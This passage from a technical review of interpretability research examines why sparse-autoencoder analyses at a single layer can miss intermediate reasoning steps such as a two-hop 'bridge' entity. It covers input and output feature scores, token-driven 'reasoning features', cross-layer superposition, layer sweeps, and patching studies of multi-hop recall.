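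How well the input and output sides can be told apart also depends on the SAE. If a feature's encoder and decoder directions are the same and the model's embeddings are tied, the input and output sides carry the same information. In the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between a feature's two directions averages about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The similarity is substantially lower at every depth in the Llama SAEs. The early part of Gemma's U-shaped curve on the output side therefore probably consists largely of input features that look like output features.

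Liu and Deng's ablation results are compatible with the near-zero output scores that Arad and colleagues found in early layers. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, removing a token-specific feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 1.36, so these early features do influence the prediction. But the next-token distribution as a whole changed little, with a KL divergence of only 0.04, compared with 0.38 at layer 40. If a token has a probability of one in a million, adding 1.36 to its logit raises that probability to only about four in a million.

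Their *input* score may not carry over to other models, however. They tested it only on Gemma 2, a tied model, which uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. The score compares the tokens that activate a feature with a list of tokens made from the feature's decoder vector and the unembedding matrix. In a tied model, that list can reveal an input feature because the vectors are shared.

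Neither study tested this, but in an untied model, an early feature that activates only on "Dallas" could have a decoder direction close to the embedding of "Dallas" and far from its unembedding vector. The list would then be meaningless and the input score near 0, even though the feature clearly encodes an input token. Liu and Deng found almost no token-specific features on the output side of Llama's early layers, which suggests that the problem would be common there. The output score is more reliable because it comes from an intervention, but it still relies on the list, so a feature that promotes tokens missing from the list would also score low.

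For an untied model, one could avoid this by making the list for the input score from $W_E e_i$ instead. One could also skip the list and count how many different tokens activate the feature.

### Why two low scores don't identify an intermediate feature

Low scores for both input and output tokens rule out only certain simple relationships between a feature and those tokens. Many kinds of feature remain, so a feature that scores low on both is not necessarily an intermediate one.

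Some features that follow neither input nor output tokens encode context. A feature that is active throughout French text, or throughout legal contracts, peaks on many different words and promotes none in particular. It can influence the answer without being the result of an intermediate step. A feature for a word the model will write several tokens later, such as a planned rhyme, can also have a low output score, because the score covers only the next token.

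Other features direct attention by changing a head's queries or keys. Liu and Deng pass each feature's decoder direction through the next layer's query and key matrices, which gives a score for every pair of features:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $q_i$ is what feature $i$ contributes to a query, $k_j$ is what feature $j$ contributes to a key, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in each. A softmax over $j$ then shows how feature $i$ would distribute its attention if it could attend to every feature in the dictionary. A feature is a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to just ten features. It is a *key hub* if the ten features that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25% of their attention.

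| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

The researchers think Llama's figures are lower partly because its dictionary is twice as large, so each feature has more competitors. In a real prompt, only a few hundred features might be active, so the percentages describe what a feature could do more than what it usually does.

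Ablation results support the classification. Removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention pattern far more than removing its control did, and the median ratio in each layer ranged from 43 to 2,161. For key hubs the ratios were 9 to 37, although the typical change in incoming attention was only about 0.001 per later position. These controls have the same weakness as the earlier ones.

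The raw attention scores were largest in magnitude in the middle layers, where token-specific features are rarest. On the Dallas prompt, a feature at "is" might cause a head to attend to "Dallas". That feature would score low for both input and output tokens, and ablating it would hurt the answer, but it wouldn't represent Texas. The analysis also covers only the next layer, so a feature that guides attention beyond that layer would appear to have no role.

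A feature can also score low on both the input and output measures because it is noise, a direction that slightly improves the reconstruction but corresponds to nothing in particular. Or it may be an ordinary input feature that the input score misses. By the middle of a network, a feature can activate on a single word even though its decoder direction no longer points towards that word's vector. How often this happens depends on how many features in the dictionary are token detectors.

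### Dictionaries organized around common word sequences

Features that follow input tokens are common in at least one widely studied model, GPT-2 small. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) examined a public set of residual-stream SAEs for this model and estimated that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. In layer 8 of 12, single tokens presented without any other text activated 76% of the features. Most of that layer's features responded to at least one of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and the rest seemed to have more interesting meanings.

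They attribute this to the training data. Some short sequences are more than a million times as frequent in web text as an arbitrary sequence of the same length, and the training objective favours common sequences. The last few tokens also largely determine the activation vector. When Dooms and Wilhelm kept only the last three tokens of a text, the activations in GPT-2 small generally stayed close to the originals at every layer. A dictionary that memorizes common sequences therefore reconstructs most activations well, and the fact that a city lies in Texas adds very little to its training signal.

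A bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily help. As the number of features grew, each responded to fewer tokens, so some of the extra capacity went into more specific token detectors.

Their remedy is to give the SAE a lookup table with one learned vector $v_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, and to add the current token's vector to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + v_t + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, d_i$$

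In "tokenized" SAEs, the features no longer have to represent which token is present. Single tokens activated fewer than 5% of the features, and the SAEs matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer features active at a time.

It is less certain that the freed features are more useful. Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each of five SAEs, without knowing which SAE each came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meanings). Adding the table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. But the public SAE, which has no table, scored 2.5, and Dooms and Wilhelm call the results preliminary. A more complex feature also doesn't necessarily carry an intermediate step. The table would mainly help here by leaving fewer token detectors in the ranking.

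GPT-2 small is old and small, and newer models may do better in their middle layers. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each feature's total activation falls on the 30 tokens that activate it most, for every layer of Gemma 3 4B. The average share was lower in the middle layers than in early or late ones, and other models showed similar trends. This measure doesn't use the logit lens, so it separately supports the finding that middle-layer features depend less on particular tokens. But a layer with a lower average can still contain many token detectors.

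### Good labels from untrained models

Researchers usually find out what a feature stands for by having a language model write a label from the texts that activate it. They then score the label by how well a model can use it to predict where the feature is active. A high score doesn't necessarily show that the feature reflects something the model under study has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on models that can't do anything. They used the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with several random versions:

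- the model at the start of training
- a version with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- a version with random weights everywhere except in the embedding and unembedding matrices

As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector every time it occurred.

Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs' reconstruction accuracy didn't clearly distinguish trained from random models either.

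A random network can produce features with good labels because it gives each token its own consistent vector, and its random layers don't destroy the differences between these vectors. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "Dallas" in a network that has learned nothing about Dallas. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random layers can preserve sparse structure in their input and may even increase it, but they don't establish which effect matters more in real transformers.

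A different measure did show a difference. For each feature, they took the share $p_t$ of its activation that falls on each token $t$, within the texts that activate it most, and computed the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that activates on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that spreads its activation equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth.

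Entropy is useful for ruling features out, since a feature with nearly all of its activation on one token is a poor candidate for an intermediate step. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, because the noise control had high entropy too.

Earlier experiments had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This is compatible with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found relatively low scores for random versions of their small models and saw the gap narrow as the models grew. In another study, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that SAEs exploit rarity, and that most meaningful words in language are rare, while useful chess concepts such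 as a fork aren't necessarily.

Their qualitative results suggest that SAEs do find something of interest in trained models, but the experiment is a reason to be careful with labels. A feature called "Texas" with an excellent label score might only detect the word, and an untrained network could contain a feature that scores just as well.

### "Reasoning features" and the words that trigger them

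Feature labels are most likely to mislead when they name a sophisticated ability such as reasoning. Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't and keeping the features whose activity differs most. The two sets of text usually differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show which difference a feature responds to.

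Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, with a comparison that looked cleaner. They labeled 1,000 high-reward solutions that a model had written during reinforcement learning as "good reasoning" and 1,000 low-reward ones as "bad reasoning", and trained an SAE on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 22. They measured how well the features separated the two groups with the silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones. The score was 0.005 for all 16,384 features and 0.79 for the subset they had picked because its features separated the groups.

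Most of that separation had little to do with reasoning quality. A simple classifier using only word counts picked the good solution over the bad one about 75% to 83% of the time. Using only three facts about form (length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed final answer) gave 70%, though that figure varied by 20 points between parts of the data. Boxed answers appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly track whether a solution is complete.

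An SAE trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups at all, which suggests the 0.79 comes from fitting this dataset. There was no SAE trained on unfiltered solutions of the same kind, so it's unclear whether the reward filter contributed anything. The study is small, with single runs and no error bars on the SAE results, but its controls are easy to run and anyone comparing two sets of text could use them.

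To find candidate reasoning features, Ma and colleagues compared worked solutions and other step-by-step answers with ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, covering six models, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two kinds of text. They then found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into the web text in several ways, such as putting three words at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding one three-word phrase. A feature that tracks reasoning shouldn't activate much when a word like "wait" or "therefore" is added to text that contains no reasoning.

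They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, and classified each feature by its strongest response. These are the counts out of 100 features for three of the combinations, all using a set of difficult mathematics problems:

| Effect of the inserted words | Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 |
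|---|---|---|---|
| Large (*d* of 0.8 or more) | 23 | 66 | 46 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 16 | 14 | 19 |
| Negligible | 55 | 11 | 23 |

Across all 22 combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features responded at least weakly. That range includes small effects, and taking the strongest of several attempts makes it easier to find some effect. But in most combinations, a quarter to two thirds of the features showed large effects, which is a serious problem for the claim that they are reasoning features.

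Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might prefer such cues. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning is $a v_1 + b g$, where $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait" and $g$ is a random vector spread over $n$ other directions. The random part stands for all the ways of expressing the same reasoning. Even with a perfect dictionary, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets the smallest to zero. The cue has one large coefficient and survives. The reasoning has many small ones, and the fraction of its squared length that the SAE recovers is at most

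$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, this bound is 48% for 100 directions and 0.3% for 900. A cue with $a = 1$ keeps a coefficient of 0.9 in both cases.

The researchers present this argument to motivate their tests, not to model real SAE training. The argument also depends on reasoning being spread thinly over many directions. A specific result such as Texas could well have its own stable direction, in which case the penalty would spare it just as it spares the cue.

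Ma and colleagues ran a harder test on 248 features that hadn't responded to inserted words. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detects and then look for counterexamples, in up to ten rounds per feature. Gemini wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning texts so that the feature should stop activating. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the procedure rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal, academic style.

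No feature qualified, partly because the standard was so strict. A feature had to respond to reasoning in general, ignore everything else and survive any paraphrase, and someone who keeps looking can probably find an exception to almost any feature. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. Reasoning could still be spread over many features, or over features that mix it with verbal cues.

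In a small additional experiment, the researchers steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three reasoning features. None improved accuracy on two difficult benchmarks, and one lowered it from 37.9% to 13.6% on a set of science questions. Steering with these features can therefore affect the model, but strong steering can disrupt a model in many ways, so they don't treat this result as evidence about what the features represent.

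A feature for one particular intermediate result needs a different test, and prompts that share the same bridge entity offer a more direct one. Inserting the word "Texas" into unrelated text should activate a Texas feature, so this procedure would classify it as driven by a token. Its input score would probably be high too. But the feature could still carry an intermediate step on the Dallas prompt, which doesn't contain the word.

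## Why one layer can miss an intermediate step

Templeton and colleagues suspected that, on the prompts where they found no intermediate step, most of the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer. Although all the information that reaches the output from the prompt has to pass through that layer, an SAE could reconstruct the layer perfectly and account for the whole answer without the missing step appearing in the ranking.

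### A complete account of a layer can leave out a step

Write $h^{\ell}_t$ for the residual stream at token $t$ as it leaves layer $\ell$. In a single forward pass, the layers above $\ell$ read only these vectors, so for a prompt of $T$ tokens the logits are some function $G_\ell$ of them:

$$y = G_{\ell}\left(h^{\ell}_1, h^{\ell}_2, \ldots, h^{\ell}_T\right)$$

The function must take the vectors from all positions as input, since an attention head above layer $\ell$ can still fetch information from an earlier token. Together, the vectors at one layer determine the answer, but they don't have to contain every intermediate step.

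This is easiest to see at the two ends of the network. The embeddings at layer 0 determine the answer to the Dallas prompt, although no layer has yet computed which state Dallas is in. After the last layer, the vector at "is" also determines the answer, but it only needs to encode "Austin", not "Texas".

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar example, in which an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Suppose a researcher runs the model on random words but replaces the neuron's output with its value from the original prompt. The model predicts "Prize" again, even though the head has copied the wrong word, because the neuron's output already includes the result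 of the head's work. Restoring one stage of the computation therefore restores the answer without revealing the earlier step.

### The layers at which a result matters

Let $w$ be the layer that writes the bridge result into the residual stream and $r$ the last layer that reads it. The result first appears in $h^{w}$, and layer $r$ reads it from $h^{r-1}$, so it can have attribution only at layers $w$ through $r-1$.

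A made-up linear chain shows what happens to the ranking. The subject feature (Dallas) has an activation of 1, and each later quantity is a multiple of the one before:

$$\text{bridge} = 4 \times \text{subject}, \qquad \text{answer} = 2 \times \text{bridge}, \qquad \text{logit} = 1.5 \times \text{answer}$$

The logit is $1 \times 4 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 12$. The slope of the logit with respect to each feature counts only the computation still to come, which gives these attributions:

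| Layers | Feature that the later layers use | Activation | Slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before $w$ | Subject | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| $w$ to $r-1$ | Bridge | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| $r$ and after | Answer | 8 | 1.5 | 12 |

The total is 12 at every layer, so each layer has a full explanation of the logit. The attribution passes from one feature to the next as the model does its work. (In a real model, the later layers are not linear and the total can change with depth.)

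Now suppose that a researcher has an SAE only at layer 6. The result depends on where the model does its two steps:

- With $(w, r) = (3, 9)$, the bridge has attribution at layers 3 to 8, so it is at the top of the ranking.
- With $(w, r) = (8, 10)$, no layer has computed the bridge yet. The ranking shows the subject, an input feature.
- With $(w, r) = (2, 5)$, the model has already turned the bridge into the answer. The ranking shows an output feature.

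These match the three kinds of ranking that Templeton and colleagues describe. The example shows only that their explanation is coherent, because a model that never computed the intermediate step could also produce a list of input or output features.

The window can be empty. If layer 5's attention block writes the bridge and its MLP block reads it, then $w = r = 5$. The bridge then matters only between the two blocks, so an SAE on any layer's output would give it no attribution.

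### "Not yet computed" and "already used"

In the last two cases on the list, the bridge has zero attribution at layer 6, but its activation is 0 with $(8, 10)$ and still 4 with $(2, 5)$. It stays at 4 because the residual stream is a sum and nothing in the example subtracts the bridge after layer 5 has read it. A researcher who looks only at the ranking can't tell these cases apart, but one who also looks up the bridge feature's activation can.

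This also explains how the answer could lie at an earlier layer, even though the sum at the middle layer should still include whatever an early layer writes. The result may still be there, but the later layers no longer depend on it.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give a hypothetical example of features that persist across layers in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Two features are present at five consecutive layers, and the model combines them into a third feature that is present at the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs at the five layers would find 13 features, because they would count each of the three features once for every layer where it is present.

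Results may persist less consistently in real models. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream from every layer of a model, so that each feature had the same direction at every layer. For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer could differ from token to token. They had expected a feature that became active at one layer to stay active in later layers.

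To measure this, they took a feature's activation at each layer as a share of its total over all layers, and computed the variance of the layer number under those shares. A feature with an activation of 3 at layer 4 and 1 at layer 5 has shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and a variance of about 0.19, while a feature active at only one layer has a variance of 0. The variance was about a hundred times as large across many tokens as for a single token. An SAE at a fixed layer might therefore detect a feature on one prompt and miss it on another.

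But a feature can disappear from this kind of dictionary while the result remains in the model. The result may move to a different direction. Lindsey and colleagues used a *crosscoder*, a dictionary whose features can span several layers and have a separate direction at each one. In an 18-layer model, many features remained substantially present across most or all layers, while their directions drifted considerably, though less than chance would produce. Some of the evidence suggests that MLP blocks pass many features on with the same meaning but write them in a different direction.

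*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) also reports large rotations across model architectures and types of concept. Its stability score averaged 0.285 over 493 concept-model pairs, while a concept that didn't rotate at all would score about 0.97. The average depends partly on how finely the method divides a concept's range of layers, since shorter stretches leave less room for rotation.

Drift may not fully explain the results of Lawson and colleagues. They used tuned-lens transformations to bring the layers into a more similar basis, and features still weren't clearly active at more layers. But these transformations apply one correction to the whole layer, so they might not undo drift that differs from feature to feature. The SAE also kept only the 32 strongest features at each position and layer. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, so a result written by one layer makes up a shrinking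 share of the vector at later layers and could drop out of the top 32 while still being present.

An inactive bridge feature therefore doesn't always mean that the model hasn't computed the bridge yet. The rest of the ranking helps here:

| Activation of the bridge feature | Its attribution | Other highly ranked features | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Mostly input | Not yet computed |
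| Active | High | Any | Computed and still needed |
| Active | Near zero | Mostly output | Already used |
| None | None | Mostly output | Already used, then erased, rotated or crowded out |

These explanations are the most likely only if the model uses a bridge at all. A feature that is active but has no attribution could also be a by-product, or its effect could be saturated. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that reading along one feature's direction also picks up any active features whose directions overlap with it. A weak activation of a Texas feature at layer 2 may therefore be interference from a feature for something else.

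### Why the window depends on the token

An intermediate result can be at different positions in different layers, so each position can have its own window. Suppose layer 4 writes Texas at "Dallas", an attention head in layer 7 copies it to "is", and layer 11 reads the copy to produce "Austin". Texas then has attribution at "Dallas" in layers 4 to 6 and at "is" in layers 7 to 10.

If the researcher looks only at the last token, layer 6 seems to contain no bridge, even though the answer depends entirely on the bridge one token earlier. At layer 9, Texas may be active at both positions, but only the copy at "is" affects the answer. That copy may also have a different direction, because the head transforms what it moves, and the dictionary could then assign it to a different feature.

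The model could equally copy "Dallas" to "is" first and work out the state there, so Texas would never appear at "Dallas". Since both orders are possible, the analysis has to include every position from the subject to the end of the prompt.

### When several layers write the same feature

Using the values $w$ and $r$ also means assuming that one layer writes the whole result, one layer is the last to read it, and nothing happens in between. This may not be true of real models. Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are in cross-layer superposition, because there is often little training pressure to put a feature in one particular layer or even to keep it in a single layer.

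Lindsey and colleagues explain that a transformer can naturally divide one step between neighbouring layers when a computation needs fewer steps than the model has layers. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so two neighbouring layers behave almost like parallel branches, except that the second also receives the first layer's output.

To see how this affects the ranking, keep the linear chain but let layers 4, 6 and 8 write 1, 2 and 1 units of the bridge. Then let layers 10 and 12 each read the bridge and write half of the answer. The total attribution is still 12:

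| Layers | Subject | Bridge | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 and 9 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 and 11 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 and after | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The model now writes the bridge in three parts, at different layers. At layer 4, the bridge has only a quarter of the attribution, so in a real ranking it could easily come below several features for words in the prompt. A residual-stream SAE at layer 8 can capture the whole bridge because the stream has added the three parts together. An SAE at layer 4 can capture only the part written by then. Templeton and colleagues consider this limitation fundamental.

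The crosscoder results are consistent with this picture but don't confirm it. In a random sample of 50 features, most peaked at one layer and became weaker on either side, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Lindsey and colleagues, who present the work as preliminary, note that much the same pattern could appear if one layer produced a feature in full and a later layer amplified it. They measured the length of each feature's decoder vector at each layer, which shows how strongly the feature is present there but not whether later layers use it.

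### What a sweep over layers should find

If the hypothesis is right, repeating the analysis at every layer should reveal the missing step. Input features should dominate the rankings in early layers, the bridge should rise and then fall in the rankings in later layers, and output features should dominate near the final layer. With cross-layer superposition, these changes should be gradual.

The hypothesis also predicts which layers to check for the bridge. If the middle layer's ranking contains mostly input features, the bridge should appear at a later layer. If it contains mostly output features, the bridge should have had its attribution at an earlier layer, though it may still be active in the middle one. Bridges that consistently appeared in the opposite direction would be hard to reconcile with the hypothesis.

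### How to run the sweep

The simplest choice is an open model that already has an SAE at every layer, such as a Gemma 2 model with the Gemma Scope dictionaries or Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes separate SAEs for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers promised to release the weights but didn't include them with the paper. SAEs for attention outputs are useful here because they might detect a bridge that a layer's attention block writes and its MLP block immediately uses.

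Before using any dictionary, a researcher can narrow down the positions with activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with whole residual-stream vectors and moving to smaller components later. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher could run the model on the same sentence with "Oakland", save the residual stream, and replace the vector at "Dallas" with the one from "Oakland". In the example with the copying head, this would change the answer to "Sacramento" at layers up to 6 and have no effect from layer 7. Replacing the vector at "is" would have no effect up to layer 6 and change the answer from layer 7. The test therefore shows at which layer the information moves, but not whether that information is the city or the state.

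The sweep itself consists of the following steps:

1. Choose the bridge in advance, and check that the model answers the question correctly.
2. At each layer, find the candidate features for the bridge again, using other texts about Texas. Because directions drift, the direction of a Texas feature from layer 6 may match nothing useful at layer 12.
3. Record the activation and the attribution of every candidate at every position, from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt.
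4. Ablate the candidates, both individually and as a group, including those with low attribution.
5. Repeat all of this on a prompt with a known bridge, one that earlier work has already found in the same model.

The known bridge is a positive control. If the sweep misses it too, the problem lies in the dictionaries or the method, and an empty result for the other prompt means very little. A negative control is also useful, because a sweep has many chances to produce a false positive. With 100 active features at each of 10 tokens in 32 layers, there are 32,000 activations to search, and a few may relate to Texas by chance. The real candidates should become inactive when the prompt names Oakland.

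Ablation may still understate the bridge's effect because the subject usually remains in the residual stream, so a later layer might compute Texas again after the researcher removes it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, but the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice.

The quality of the dictionary also varies between layers. He et al. replaced the activations of Qwen3-1.7B with their SAEs' reconstructions and measured how much of the model's performance remained. For the residual stream, performance held up well at the first two layers, was markedly worse at layers 2 to 4 (counting from 0), and gradually recovered at deeper layers. Yet the SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance throughout the network. An empty ranking at layer 3 might therefore be due to a poor dictionary, and this might not be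 apparent from variance explained, the usual reconstruction score.

A more direct check is to see how much attribution falls on what the SAE failed to reconstruct. With $\mathbf{x}$ for the residual stream vector and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for its reconstruction, the attribution of the whole vector splits into three parts:

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m \cdot \mathbf{x} = \underbrace{\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m \cdot \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \text{attr}_i}_{\text{features}} + \underbrace{\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})}_{\text{error}}$$

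If the error term is large compared with the features, the bridge could be in the part that the dictionary doesn't cover. A small error term doesn't rule this out, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

One can also train a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the state from the activations at each layer. If the probe can identify Texas where no feature does, the dictionary probably lacks a feature for it. However, Shi and colleagues place probes near the bottom of their scale of evidence, because a probe's success doesn't establish that the model uses the information.

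### What would count against the hypothesis

One more empty layer is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the window may be at other layers. In a 12-layer model, there are 66 possible pairs of $w$ and $r$ with $w < r$. An SAE at layer 6 would show the bridge in 36 of them. If layer 6 is empty, 30 pairs remain possible, and if layer 3 is empty too, 21 remain. If layer 9 is also empty, 12 remain, all with windows of one or two layers. The pairs aren't equally likely, so these counts aren't probabilities, but they show how a short window can fall between the layers a researcher checks.

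A sweep over all 12 layers that found no bridge feature would rule out every one of these pairs. It would count against the hypothesis for that prompt if it also covered all the relevant positions and the space between attention and MLP blocks, used dictionaries known to contain the bridge feature, and found the known bridge in the control prompt. That would leave other kinds of explanation, such as a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that never goes through Texas. Without evidence that the dictionaries contain the feature, the sweep could have found nothing because they lack it.

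Even a convincing failure to find the intermediate step on one prompt wouldn't refute the general hypothesis, because Templeton and colleagues offered it as an explanation for a group of failures. To test it, a researcher would need to choose a set of prompts for which the middle layer showed no intermediate step, before looking at any other layer. The results would support the hypothesis if the sweep across layers found the step for most of these prompts, and count against it if the sweep found the step for only a few of them but still found it in the controls.

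## Where in the network intermediate results have been found

Researchers have searched every layer of several models for intermediate results, mostly with tools other than SAEs. Much of this work uses two-step questions, because the bridge entity is known in advance.

### The layers where the bridge and the answer become readable

Work on this began with the recall of single facts. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) blocked attention between chosen positions and found that information moves between them over several layers. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) studied two-step questions and found evidence that models form the intermediate answer without writing it down, but didn't trace that answer through layers and positions.

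Biran, Gottesman and colleagues traced the intermediate result in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate result is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a question if the model still gave the answer with part of the first step missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". For each of six models, they sampled between 172 and 656 questions that the model answered correctly.

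Biran and colleagues read the vectors with *Patchscopes*, a method that copies a vector from one run of the model into a second prompt. The second prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with a placeholder, "x". They replaced the vector at "x" with one from the question and checked whether the model then named John Lennon. They tried inserting vectors from every layer of the first run at every layer of the second.

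The table gives the average layer at which each item first became readable in correctly answered questions, as a percentage of the model's depth:

| Model | Layers | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 28% | 48% | 51% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 19% | 46% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 28% | 45% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 34% | 44% | 38% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 17% | 36% | 44% |
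| Pythia 12B | 36 | 14% | 34% | 38% |

In every model, the bridge became readable at the subject ("Imagine") before the answer became readable at the last token. Three tests, including one that blocked attention, showed that information from the subject reached the last token at an average of 31% to 40% of the model's depth, which fits this order.

The order at the last token is less clear. In three of the six models, the answer appears earlier on average than the bridge. But the two averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't show which came first on any particular question.

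Even with every layer available, Patchscopes found the bridge at the subject in only 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions. The answer gives a rough check on how much the method misses, because the model outputs it and so it must be present at the last token by the final layer. Patchscopes found it there in only 71% to 86% of cases. In the two Pythia models, the rates for the bridge and the answer are within five percentage points of each other, so most of the missing bridges could be reading failures. In Llama 3 8B, the rates are 46% for the bridge and 74% for the answer, so the model may have answered some questions without forming the bridge at the subject.

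### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues also sampled questions that a model answered incorrectly even though it could recall each fact separately. Using Patchscopes, they still found the bridge at the subject in 41% to 78% of these. They suspected that the model often forms the bridge too late. If the bridge forms after the layers that can retrieve Lennon's spouse, no remaining layer can use it.

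To test this, they saved a vector from a later layer and ran the same prompt again, inserting the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This method, called *back-patching*, sends the vector through some of the layers a second time. It corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

Biran and colleagues counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so these rates measure the share of failures that at least one pair could fix. The direct evidence that the bridge is resolved too late is also mixed. In the failed questions, it became readable later in four of the six models and slightly earlier in the other two. Back-patching still suggests that earlier layers can often use the vector in ways that later layers can't.

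### A bridge that the upper layers can't use

A more controlled experiment gives a similar explanation for some failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, each linking one entity to another by a relation. The training data contained every fact individually, but only 95% of them also appeared in two-step combinations.

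The trained model answered new two-step questions perfectly when both steps used facts from the 95%. With more training, it also improved on questions whose first step used one of the isolated facts. Its accuracy stayed near chance throughout training when the second step used an isolated fact.

Each question consisted of an entity, a first relation and a second relation. With the logit lens, Zhang and colleagues found strong evidence of the bridge entity at the first relation by layer 5. After that layer, the probability of the answer rose at the second relation. They also replaced the layer-5 vector at the first relation with a vector for the same bridge entity, taken from a different fact. As training went on, the model answered correctly increasingly often after this replacement, and its accuracy on new combinations rose at the same time. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered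 the model's accuracy, so the later layers depend on what is at that position.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to how the model learns single facts. For a single fact, the lower layers compute the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. The upper layers learn to look up a fact from an internal vector for the bridge only if that fact appears as the second step of a training question.

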